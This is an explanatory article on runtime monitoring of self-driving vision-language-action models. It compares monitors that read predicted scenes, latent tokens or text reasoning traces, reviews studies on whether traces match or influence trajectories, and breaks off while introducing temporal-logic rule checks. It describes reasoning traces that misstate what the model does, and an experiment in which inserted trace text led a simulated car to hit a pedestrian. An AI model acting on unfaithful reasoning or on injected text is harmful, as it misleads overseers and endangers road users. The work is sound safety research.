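# Monitoring self-driving models through the scenes they predict

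## What driving models predict and what a monitor can read

A runtime monitor checks a self-driving car's software while the car drives and raises an alarm when it detects a likely failure. The car then switches to a fallback, which is either a simpler controller or a manoeuvre such as slowing to a stop. How much a monitor can check depends on what the driving software produces. Some driving models write out their reasoning in sentences before they choose a path, and a monitor can search those sentences for signs of trouble. Several recent models instead predict how the scene will develop, as a camera image, an overhead map or a list of learned numbers, and use that prediction as context for choosing a path.

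There are three main proposals for monitoring these models. A program can check the predicted scene against traffic rules, a trained detector can look for warning signs in the learned numbers, or a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and produces text) can describe the predicted images. Each has to compete with two older options, monitoring written reasoning where it exists and checking only the chosen path.

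### From camera images to a planned trajectory

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single network that takes camera images and instructions and outputs a trajectory. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical design. An image encoder turns each camera frame into a series of tokens, vectors that a language model can handle like words. The car's recent speed and turning become tokens too. A language model processes this sequence and produces new tokens one at a time. Each new token stands for one of 1,024 typical moves, which are small shifts forward, sideways and in heading over a tenth of a second. Adding up 64 of these moves gives the trajectory, meaning the positions and speeds planned for the model's own car over the next 6.4 seconds.

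The network learns mostly by imitating recorded human drives. Developers adjust it until its trajectories come close to the human driver's. They usually score it by average trajectory error, the mean distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions.

A driving model can generate reasoning tokens between its inputs and the trajectory. In a text-reasoning model, these tokens form sentences, called the text trace, and the trajectory tokens that follow depend on both the images and the sentences. The reasoning tokens can also hold the output of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually given the car's actions. This is attractive partly because a network trained to forecast the whole scene has to predict far more than one trained only on recorded trajectories. A recorded trajectory supplies only a few numbers per example, and a network can match them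 by learning shortcuts.

### A predicted camera frame

The most literal version of this idea comes from Alibaba's mapping division and Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zeng, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *FutureSightDrive* that text is too compressed a format for driving. A sentence can describe a van merging from the right, but it gives only a rough idea of where the van will be and when. Their model therefore generates a picture of the road ahead at a future moment, with lane dividers drawn in red and three-dimensional boxes around other road users.

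Zeng and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, and added the codes of an image tokenizer to its vocabulary. The tokenizer represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed codebook, so the model can generate an image one code at a time, as it generates text, and a decoder converts the codes to pixels. In pretraining, the model learns to generate the lane dividers first, then the bounding boxes, then the full frame, because frames generated in one go may break physical laws. That sequence would take too long on the road, so there the model combines the dividers, boxes and scene in a single frame of 128 by 192 pixels, for the front camera only. It then works out the trajectory from the present images and the generated frame, in effect finding the movement that leads from one to the other.

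Zeng and colleagues tested four versions of the same model on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

| What fills the reasoning slot | Average trajectory error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 m | 0.58% |
| Text | 0.97 m | 0.53% |
| Future frame plus text | 0.98 m | 0.50% |
| Future frame with lanes and boxes drawn in | 0.96 m | 0.40% |

A collision here means that the planned path overlaps another road user's recorded position. The model never drives, and other road users don't react to it. The comparison changes only the reasoning format, and the marked-up frame does better than text, but by only 0.13 percentage points, or roughly eight of the 6,019 validation samples.

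### An overhead sketch

In June 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPENG presented X-Mind, a framework that forecasts a diagram instead of a photograph. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the diagram an abstract sketch in *X-Mind*. It shows the scene from above, with the car as a red rectangle, other road users as yellow or blue rectangles, and lane markings and road boundaries as lines. A panel in the top left corner shows the state of the traffic lights, and a cyan area marks the route. A bar at the bottom left shows the car's speed in green, how far it is below the speed limit in white, and any speed above the limit in red.

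A forecast consists of 12 such sketches in sequence, which a compression network squeezes into 96 tokens. The generation method is a form of diffusion, in which a network starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Diffusion normally requires running the network many times over. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the layers of the driving model into five blocks and perform one step after each block, so that a single pass through the model completes the sketch. If zₖ is the noisy sketch at step k and vₖ the direction of change that the network predicts, the update is

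zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) · vₖ

with t rising from 0 (pure noise) through 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 to 1 (the finished sketch). The trajectory tokens draw on this compressed version as it becomes clearer. A separate decoder turns it into pictures that a person can look at.

XPENG (2026) claims that text-based reasoning "struggles to accurately express complex environmental geometry", but the paper doesn't test this because it has no text-reasoning baseline. It compares the sketch only with bulkier kinds of forecast and with the same model without a forecast. Adding the sketch to this base model cut sideways trajectory error by 26% and lengthwise error by 9%, and the model took 1.1 times as long to run. Predicting camera images took 22 times as long as the base model and helped less. X-Mind's results on delay are therefore evidence against predicting images, but they don't show whether sketches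 are faster than sentences.

In another of the paper's experiments, the model drew only the present scene and forecast nothing, yet it still achieved about 84% of the full reduction in sideways error and 75% of the full reduction in lengthwise error. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning to draw a tidy map, with prediction adding a smaller gain, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that the core advantage comes from prediction.

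XPENG also describes the visualised forecasts as a way to validate the algorithm, debug software and build user trust, and in a shorter release XPENG (2026) promised better "transparency and system validation". So far these are only the company's claims. The paper shows example sketches beside camera views but reports no experiment in which an engineer or a program used the sketches to catch a fault.

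There is also no good evidence that X-Mind runs in cars on sale. Zhao and colleagues write that the system "successfully deploys" on vehicle platforms, but all their experiments use recorded data, and they give its speed only as a multiple of the base model's, without naming a chip or giving a time in milliseconds. XPENG's own announcement calls the design "highly feasible" for mass production, which is a claim about the future. In a July article, *为了让车看懂道路，小鹏给AI造了个“原生大脑”* (2026), the trade outlet Chedongxi (车东西) still treated use in production cars as a future step and asked whether the extra 10% of delay could become a hazard in extreme conditions.

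XPENG's customers have VLA 2.0, a driving model that had entered mass production by early June, according to XPENG (2026). In late August, CleanTechnica's *XPENG Drives Physical AI To Next Level* (2026) reported that VLA 2.0's 6.3.0 update would include X-Foresight, a sister framework that predicts future camera images, with predictions limited to six seconds ahead to save computing power. The article does not mention X-Mind. By 25 November, when XPENG (2026) presented its next architecture, VLA 2.0 had reached version 6.4.0. As of early December 2026, XPENG is not known to have said that X-Mind is part of any version on the road.

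### Latent tokens

LCDrive, which Tan and colleagues built at NVIDIA and two universities, makes the forecasts that are hardest for a person to follow. They consist of latent tokens, which are learned vectors that represent part of a scene but that a person cannot read directly.

The model reasons in one-second steps. It begins with tokens that summarise how nearby road users have just been moving. It then proposes one second of driving, using ten tokens from the same table of moves as its final trajectory. Next it produces two latent tokens that summarise what up to 64 surrounding road users will do during that second, as seen from where the proposed move would put the car. Then it proposes another second. After five steps, it starts again with a second candidate future. It then produces the final trajectory, with both candidates as context.

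The latent tokens are limited by their training data, because recorded traffic cannot react to a move the car never made. To build the training target for a proposal, Tan and colleagues recompute the other road users' recorded positions from the car's hypothetical position. The tokens can thus represent how the recorded traffic would look from a different spot, but this training does not teach the model that a driver behind would brake if the car cut in. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model only for ending up close to the human driver's path.

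Tan and colleagues give three reasons for not reasoning in text. Language describes geometry and interactions between road users poorly, generating long passages takes time, and the trajectory can contradict the sentences that precede it. In their main result, their model has an average trajectory error of 1.626 m, compared with 1.650 m for a text-reasoning model and 1.762 m for a model without reasoning. The text-reasoning model had the advantage of a training dataset more than 100 times as large.

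Even so, the evidence is more mixed than Tan and colleagues present it. LCDrive leads on three of the six measures they report, and the text model leads on the other three. LCDrive's trajectories collide slightly less often within five seconds (0.84% of clips against 0.91%), but they leave the drivable area more often over the same period (3.3% against 3.0%). They also write that LCDrive has the lower trajectory error in every type of scenario, but in their table the text model has the lower error in 9 of 15. One of the text model's largest leads is in cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the car's lane (1.88 m against 2.39 m). A forecast of other road users should help with exactly this kind of interaction. General driving, which makes up 30% of the clips, accounts for much of LCDrive's overall lead.

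The claim of faster inference is even weaker. The paper gives no timings, and LCDrive generates 120 reasoning tokens by default, while the text model averages about 72. Smaller versions of LCDrive use 20 to 60 tokens and still improve on a model without reasoning, but they were tested with the true positions of other road users instead of the model's own predictions.

### What a monitor could read

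These designs leave a monitor with quite different material.

| Material | Example | What the monitor has to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trace | Text-reasoning models | Search or classify sentences | The sentences may not match the trajectory |
| Predicted frame | FutureSightDrive | Find lanes and road users in the pixels, or describe them in words | Low resolution, front view only |
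| Overhead map | X-Mind | Decode the tokens, then measure distances and check lights and speed | Covers only what the sketch format includes |
| Latent tokens | LCDrive | Learn from examples which patterns precede failures | No ready way to turn them back into a scene |
| Planned trajectory | Every model here | Compare the path with the road and the obstacles around the car | Does not include the movements of others |

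The overhead map seems the most convenient for a rule-based program to read, since X-Mind already draws the speed limit and traffic lights into it. With a camera frame, the monitor first has to estimate distances from a small image, although the boxes and lane lines in FutureSightDrive's frames should make that easier.

A monitor can read most of LCDrive's reasoning, even though it is called latent. Of the 120 reasoning tokens, 100 are proposed moves from the same table as the final trajectory, so a monitor can look them up and convert them into candidate paths. The other 20 contain the forecast of everyone else on the road, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model offers no easy way to recover a human-readable picture from them.

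### The planner's own forecast and a separate forecast

All three of these models produce their forecasts as part of choosing a trajectory, so the forecasts are the planner's own. A monitor could instead get a separate forecast from a world model that has no part in driving the car. The two kinds of forecast are useful for answering different questions, and it is easy to credit one with the strengths of the other.

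Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the planned trajectory continues at full speed. If the planner's forecast shows the pedestrian still on the kerb two seconds later, the plan may rest on the assumption that the pedestrian will wait. If the forecast shows the pedestrian in the lane and the trajectory passes through the same spot, the model's outputs conflict, which is a good reason for the monitor to raise an alarm. Both interpretations assume that the forecast influences the trajectory, which needs to be tested experimentally.

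If the driving model misses the pedestrian, its forecast shows an empty road and its trajectory suits one, so a monitor that compares the two finds nothing wrong. A separate network that makes its own forecast may detect the pedestrian. However, its forecast cannot show what the planner's trajectory is based on, and producing it requires extra computing power in the car. The two networks will also tend to miss some of the same things if they use the same cameras and learn from similar recordings.

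Models also differ in whether their forecasts depend on a particular action. FutureSightDrive and X-Mind first generate one expected future, then derive the trajectory from it. LCDrive instead predicts what follows each proposed move. To predict what would happen if the car carried out its final plan, a monitor needs a world model that takes that plan as input. This is easier to arrange with a separate forecast.

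### How to score a monitor

Most monitors produce a risk score for each stretch of driving and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Four measures describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random failure as riskier than a random non-failure. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

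In a hypothetical example, a monitor scores 12 short drives, two of which end in failure. The failures score 0.9 and 0.4. Among the ten safe drives, one scores 0.7, one scores 0.5 and the rest score below 0.4. With the threshold at 0.6, one failure and one safe drive trigger an alarm. Recall and precision are both 1 in 2, or 50%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches both failures, which raises recall to 100%, but two safe drives now trigger an alarm, which doubles the false-alarm rate to 20%.

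AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one failure and one safe drive, in which the failure has the higher score. Two failures and ten safe drives make 20 pairs. The failure with a score of 0.9 ranks above all ten safe drives and the one with 0.4 ranks above eight, so AUROC is 18 out of 20, or 0.90.

Real failures are much rarer than two in 12. If the same monitor, with its threshold at 0.4, ran on 10,000 drives with ten failures among them, it would catch all ten but also raise 1,998 false alarms. Precision would fall to about 0.5%, while recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC would stay the same. A fallback that slowed the car at each alarm would intervene in about one drive in five, almost always unnecessarily.

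## The case for reading text reasoning

A monitor can read a text trace to find out which manoeuvre the model has planned and why. Suppose the trace is "change lane to the left because traffic ahead is slow and there is a gap". A program can check the lane change against the planned trajectory, and the slow traffic and the gap against the camera images. A trajectory without a trace is harder to interpret. If it bends left, the car may be changing lanes, following a curve or heading for the kerb.

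Such a monitor doesn't need past failures to learn from, because a general-purpose language model can already read the sentence. An engineer who later investigates an alarm can read it too.

The simplest monitor would search the reasoning trace for signs of trouble, but it could miss a dangerous path if the trace sounds sensible. A stronger monitor would compare the trace with the trajectory and raise an alarm when the trajectory does not carry out the manoeuvre in the trace. This works only if the traces usually describe the scene correctly.

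### How often the traces are right

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested the idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters that is a common choice for research on driving traces. They ran it in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. From these runs they collected 150 pairs, each made up of a short trace and the 6.4-second trajectory that came with it. Two of the authors then judged by hand whether the traces were reliable, without using the trajectories. A reliable trace had to pass three tests:

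- Grounding: the camera images support every fact that the trace gives as a reason.
- Safety: the proposed manoeuvre would be safe in the actual scene.
- Coherence: the reasons justify the manoeuvre, and the trace does not contradict itself.

A third of the traces (50 of 150) failed at least one test. Grounding was the main problem, with 43 failures. One trace was about keeping distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Six traces were incoherent, and seven contained an unsafe plan, such as moving left to overtake with an oncoming car in the opposite lane.

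The traces were most reliable for routine driving. They passed in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, 3 of 8 cases of yielding and 3 of 10 cases of speeding up to overtake. This is a drawback for monitoring, because the traces are weakest in the manoeuvres that depend most on other road users. The overall figure of 33.3% does not apply to ordinary roads, because Yu and colleagues chose the pairs for variety.

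They then compared each of the 100 reliable traces with its trajectory and found 26 mismatches. Typical mismatches would be a trajectory that stays in its lane when the trace describes a lane change, or one that only slows down when the trace describes a full stop.

### Comparing a sentence with a path

People can spot these mismatches by looking at a map and a video, but a program has to compare free-form language with a list of coordinates. Yu and colleagues built three monitors for this.

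The rule-based monitor translates the reasoning trace and the trajectory into actions from a fixed list. It looks up the trace's wording in a dictionary of 200 phrases and applies thresholds to the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every action in the trace also appears in the trajectory, in the same order.

The ego-frame monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge receives the trace and the car's planned position and motion at 0.8-second intervals, measured relative to the direction the car faces at the start. It rates how consistent the two are from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

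The lane-aware monitor gives the judge the same information plus the car's position relative to its lane. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and measures how far each point k of the trajectory lies to the side of each route j. It then picks the route with the smallest total squared offset,

route = arg minⱼ Σₖ eₖ,ⱼ²

and passes the offsets from that route to the judge.

One of the pairs shows why this helps. The trace was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The road curved to the right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. The coordinates alone seem to contradict the trace, and the ego-frame monitor raised an alarm. Relative to its lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

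Yu and colleagues compare the monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Here, these scores measure how well the monitors detect the 26 mismatches, not driving failures. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the ego-frame monitor raised 33 alarms, of which 18 were correct, for an F1 of 0.61. The lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct, for a precision of 84%, a recall of 81% and an F1 of 0.82, the best result in the study.

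Lane information helped all four judges, raising their F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did better with lane information (0.71) than Opus 5.5 did without it. Some of the gain may come from the adapted instructions and worked examples that the lane-aware monitor also used. This monitor also needs a detailed map, which not every car has.

Some of the remaining errors come from wording. For example, Qwen3.5-4B rejected a trace about stopping because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. Others arise because the judges receive no information about other road users. They have to infer from the car's own speed whether it is keeping its distance, so they can mistake mild acceleration for closing the gap.

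### Which dangers the alarms catch

A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, so Yu and colleagues labelled each trajectory as safe or unsafe, independently of its trace. Among the 100 pairs with reliable traces, 27% of the mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones.

They also ran two simple monitors that do not read the trace. SelfOracle uses a network to compress and reconstruct camera images, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, which suggests an unfamiliar scene. The headway monitor raises an alarm when another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds.

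| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Ego-frame, Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 | Not measured |
| Rule-based | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| SelfOracle, basic version | 3 | 16 | Not measured |
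| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 | Not measured |
| Headway | 4 | 33 | Not measured |

The lane-aware monitor caught the same number of unsafe trajectories with every judge. The two it missed matched their traces, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed them. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, it caught 7 to 10, depending on the judge, while the monitors that ignore the trace caught 1 to 4.

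These results favour text, but SelfOracle and the headway rule are basic methods to compare it with. The simulator does not supply the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that better safety monitors need. The test also included only nine unsafe trajectories, so a recall of 78% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 94%. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently checked only ten.

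The hand screening is a bigger problem. The full set of 150 pairs contains 17 unsafe trajectories. Eight of them came with unreliable traces, which Yu and colleagues removed before testing the monitors. A monitor in a car would also have to handle such traces. It might catch some of the eight unsafe trajectories, but it could also pass a trajectory that faithfully follows a bad trace. No one has yet shown that a program can do the screening.

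False alarms would be a problem on the road too. Even with the best judge, the monitor flagged about one in five safe trajectories, and only 28% of the trajectories it flagged were unsafe. In the sample, 9% of trajectories were unsafe. Precision would be much lower in ordinary driving, where unsafe trajectories are rarer.

A stricter alarm rule can reduce false alarms. When Yu and colleagues required two mismatches in a row before the lane-aware monitor with Qwen3.5-4B raised an alarm, its precision for mismatches rose from 58% to 88%, but its recall fell from 88% to 60%. They did not test whether acting on the alarms makes the car safer.

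### The delay before an alarm

Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 52 m. Qwen3.5-4B, which Yu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, took 30.5 seconds. The judges spend most of this time generating text before giving a score.

Jev 1.14 avoids this step by producing a probability for each possible score. It took 0.10 seconds even over a network connection, close to the speed needed to check every plan. However, it had the lowest F1 of the lane-aware versions (0.65) and raised false alarms on 42% of safe trajectories. Yu and colleagues could not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, because they used a batch service that does not report the delay for each request. There is therefore no evidence yet that one judge can be fast enough and accurate enough.

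A monitor may not need to check every plan, because each one covers several seconds and overlaps with the next. How often it would need to check is an open question.

### Whether the trace influences the trajectory

An alarm can be useful even if the trace doesn't affect the trajectory, as long as mismatches and danger tend to occur together. Whether the trace affects the trajectory matters more when there is no alarm. If a model produces the trace and the trajectory separately from the same images, a good reason in the trace may have nothing to do with why the car is turning.

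Researchers test whether the trace influences the plan by replacing the trace with other text and having the model plan again from the same images. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber did this in *VLADriveBench* (2026), using Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated scenery. On an empty road, inserting "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the car's planned travel over the next two seconds by 0.35 m on average. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 m, and a sentence about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m.

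These changes to a single plan are small, but they add up over repeated plans. When the researchers kept inserting the sentence about the stationary car, the self-driving car travelled 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the model's own traces. As a control, they inserted the model's original sentence, which did not change the planned trajectory at all, so the insertion procedure itself did not cause the braking.

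In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) concluded that the same model does not use its trace to plan. They took one scene from the nuScenes recordings, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and inserted five traces that called for incompatible manoeuvres, including emergency braking and turns in both directions. Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same trajectory each time, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's recent motion from it.

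A larger study from October 2026 helps to settle the disagreement. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on real recordings in the format it normally uses. They reversed the decision in the trace, negated it or replaced it with a decision from another scene. Rewording alone might shift the trajectory a little, so they also paraphrased each trace and subtracted that effect. The changes in meaning moved the trajectory by a further 0.48 to 0.64 m on average.

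| | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Two empty simulated routes, plus tests with obstacles | One recorded scene | A set of 349 recorded events |
| Inserted text | Brake or accelerate | Five incompatible manoeuvres | Reversed, negated or borrowed decisions |
| Check on the method | Reinserted the original trace | None described | Reinserted the original trace and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase |
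| Measurement | Metres | Visual comparison of plotted trajectories | Metres |
| Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | None seen | Yes |

The most likely explanation for the conflict is a weakness in the test by Chembu and colleagues. Part of the weakness may be that they judged the effect from plots, where a shift of a few tens of centimetres is easy to miss. A more basic problem is that the new text may never have reached the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that generates the trajectory. If the images had simply outweighed the text, hiding them should have given the text more influence, as it did for OpenREAD, another model in the same test, but it made no difference for Alpamayo 1.5.

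This could happen because Alpamayo's trajectory generator uses internal vectors that the language model computes while writing the sentence, rather than reading the sentence directly. A test that changes the words therefore has to recompute those vectors. Nguyen and colleagues did so and checked the result, but Chembu and colleagues describe no such check.

The simulator could also have exaggerated the effect that Nguyen and colleagues found. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage, so unfamiliar computer graphics may reduce the influence of the images and increase that of the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. But the simulator doesn't account for the whole effect, since Manalu and colleagues also found one with real footage.

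The trace's influence on the trajectory is still limited. Manalu and colleagues found that blanking the cameras moved the trajectory by 3.28 m on average, and that changing the meaning of the trace had 14% to 19% of that effect. Blanking the cameras is an extreme intervention, so even 19% is not negligible. But deleting the trace had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so although text can steer Alpamayo 1.5, the model seems to plan much the same path without it.

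### Agreement and influence are different things

A model does not necessarily use its traces to plan, even when they match its trajectories. Nguyen and colleagues also tested ORION, another driving VLA model. Its traces agreed with its changes in speed more often than Alpamayo's did in many situations, including the approach to a stopped car. But when the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, ORION planned to travel slightly further. Filling the trace with repetitions of the word "depicts" made it slow down more than inserting a sentence from one of its own braking episodes did. The text's length and form affected the trajectory, but its meaning apparently did not.

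Manalu and colleagues found a similar contrast with AutoVLA, a model that generates its trajectory from a table of typical moves. On one dataset, when its trace mentioned moving left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. But changing the content of the trace usually affected the trajectory less than deleting the trace. With Alpamayo 1.5, the trajectory ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance.

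The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 probably makes its traces look worse than they are. Manalu and colleagues judged direction from where the trajectory ended and describe no correction for bends in the road. The same error occurred in the ego-frame monitor's handling of the trash bin. If the road curves several metres to the right, a car that nudges half a metre to the left still ends up to the right of where it started. Yu and colleagues took the lane into account and found mismatches in 26% of pairs, although they had removed the unreliable traces first.

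The choice of method could also affect other measurements. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) scored the traces of Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful? Probing Safety of Chain-of-Causation in Autonomous Driving Models*. According to Yu and colleagues, the scoring relied on keywords and simple rules about motion. The rule-based monitor works similarly, and it missed 17 of the 26 mismatches in *Drive the Thoughts*.

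Traces can respond to changes in the scene. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that a trace had named as the reason for a manoeuvre. In the cases they evaluated, the new trace no longer mentioned the object. However, the new trajectory did not always follow the new trace, a mismatch that a consistency check could catch.

### Training for more faithful traces

Supporters of text monitoring can reply that these are faults of present models, and that developers could train better ones. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried this with a learned critic, a small vision-language model that looks for breaks in a chain of reasoning. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move and a short label for the manoeuvre, then produces a trajectory. The critic estimates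 the probability c that each of five links holds, including the link between the justification and the trajectory. During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward is roughly

reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log c

summed over the five links, with a further reward for keeping to the format. The logarithm is zero when the critic is certain that a link holds and strongly negative when it is nearly certain that the link fails. The model therefore loses a lot of reward for a single clear contradiction.

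Foutter and colleagues trained the model on drives in the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany.

| Training | Trajectory error | All five links consistent | Trajectory fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for low trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward from a general vision-language judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
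| Reward from the learned critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The critic produced the most consistent traces, but trajectory error was about 4% higher than with the trajectory reward alone. Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded these final results, so some of the lead could come from fitting Gemini's grading tendencies. In a separate check, however, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples.

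The evidence from rare hazards is much thinner. Foutter and colleagues added dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images and counted how often the trace and the trajectory both responded appropriately. Their model did so in 7.6% of cases (about five images) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

Another approach is to take the reasoning from a system that actually uses it. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran conventional rule-based planners in simulation and recorded which safety rules were active, which manoeuvres the planner evaluated and why it chose one. It turned these records into text and trained a driving VLA model to produce both the text and the planner's trajectory. With three cameras, the model's average error over three seconds was 0.26, compared with 0.47 for the same model trained without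 reasoning. Training on a shorter version of the text gave an error of 0.28, so the text does not have to be long to be useful.

Gao and colleagues argue that this links reasoning to action by construction. That is true of the planner, whose rules determine its path, but the trained model could still learn to produce the text and the trajectory separately. Their experiments measure only how close the model's trajectory is to the planner's, so they don't rule this out. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, since a model can write a perfectly consistent trace and still choose its path by other means.

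Comparing the two Alpamayo models gives better evidence that training can increase a trace's influence on the trajectory. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the sentence about a stationary car, Alpamayo-R1 shortened its planned progress by 0.07 m and Alpamayo 1.5 by 0.39 m. Manalu and colleagues found a similar gap when they inserted decisions from other scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, the newer model, had additional reinforcement learning to align its traces and trajectories, which probably explains at least part of the difference. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

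This kind of training may weaken a model's wider reasoning. Chembu and colleagues asked a range of models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model used as its baseline, answered 70.6%. They suspect that rewarding agreement with typical trajectories caused the lower score, but they base this on only three driving models. Alpamayo 1.5 also scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing, and they counted unreadable answers as wrong, so trouble with the answer format may explain some of the gap.

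Greater influence also makes errors in the trace more dangerous. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text about accelerating on a clear road into Alpamayo 1.5. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped when it used its own traces. With the pedestrian in the centre of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. It braked for a stopped car in the lane regardless of the text. In the crashes, the car did what the inserted text described, so a consistency check would have found no mismatch. To catch such errors, a monitor has to compare the trace with the scene, which Yu and colleagues did by hand.

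## The case for checking predicted scenes against traffic rules

A monitor that compares a text trace with a trajectory cannot catch a car that does exactly what a bad trace describes. Traffic rules are a standard from outside the model, so crossing a stop line at a red light is illegal whatever the model wrote beforehand. A program can check for this if it has the positions of the car, the line and the light over the next few seconds. A predicted scene may contain that information.

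The idea appeals to researchers in formal methods, who state requirements in mathematical notation and check systems against them. A written rule always gives the same verdict on the same input. By contrast, the number of false alarms in *Drive the Thoughts* depended on which language model was the judge. An engineer can also trace an alarm to a clause of the traffic code and the values that violated it, which helps after a crash. A rule needs no recordings of past failures, and when the law changes, developers can replace the rule without retraining a network.

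A hand-written rule may be nearly as accurate as a trained network. In *DriveReferee*, Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed geometric rule and a trained network the same predicted overhead map and candidate trajectories. The network had learned from 66,385 labelled examples but did not measurably improve on the rule. However, the rule covered only collisions and leaving the road, which are easier to define than much of traffic law.

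### From a predicted scene to an alarm

The check has four steps:

1. A program extracts the cars, pedestrians, lanes, stop lines and signals from the predicted scene. The result is a table of positions, speeds and colours, with one row for each moment of the forecast.
2. Engineers translate the law into temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. They do this once, in advance.
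3. The program applies the formula to the table and computes a signed margin, which is positive if the car obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it.
4. If the margin falls below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Much of the work on driving uses signal temporal logic, a version that handles measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its two main operators are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), usually with a time window in seconds. The formula □[0,5](speed < 14) is true if the car stays below 14 m/s throughout the next five seconds. The formula ◇[0,3](speed < 0.5) is true if the car slows below 0.5 m/s at some point in the next three seconds. Many traffic rules combine the two:

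□(trigger → ◇[0,K] response)

Whenever the trigger occurs, the response has to follow within K seconds.

The formal name for the margin is robustness. For a simple condition such as speed < 14, it is 14 minus the speed. Larger formulas follow fixed rules:

- margin(not A) = −margin(A)
- margin(A and B) = the smaller of the two margins
- margin(A or B) = the larger of the two margins
- margin(always A) = the smallest margin of A in the time window
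- margin(eventually A) = the largest margin of A in the time window

The margin for a rule such as "always below 90 km/h" is measured at the worst moment. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the car's speed peaks at 85 km/h, the margin is 5 km/h.

### A red light, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), 40 m from the stop line, and the light ahead is red and will stay red. Let d be the distance from the front of the car to the line, which becomes negative once the car has crossed. A simple version of the rule is

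□[0,T](red → d > 0)

where T is the length of the forecast. "If red, then d > 0" means the same as "not red, or d > 0". The program can give "not red" a huge positive margin when the light is another colour and a huge negative one when it is red. The margin of the whole formula is then the smallest value of d at any moment when the light is red.

If the car brakes at a constant rate a, then until it stops

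d(t) = 40 − 13.9t + ½at²

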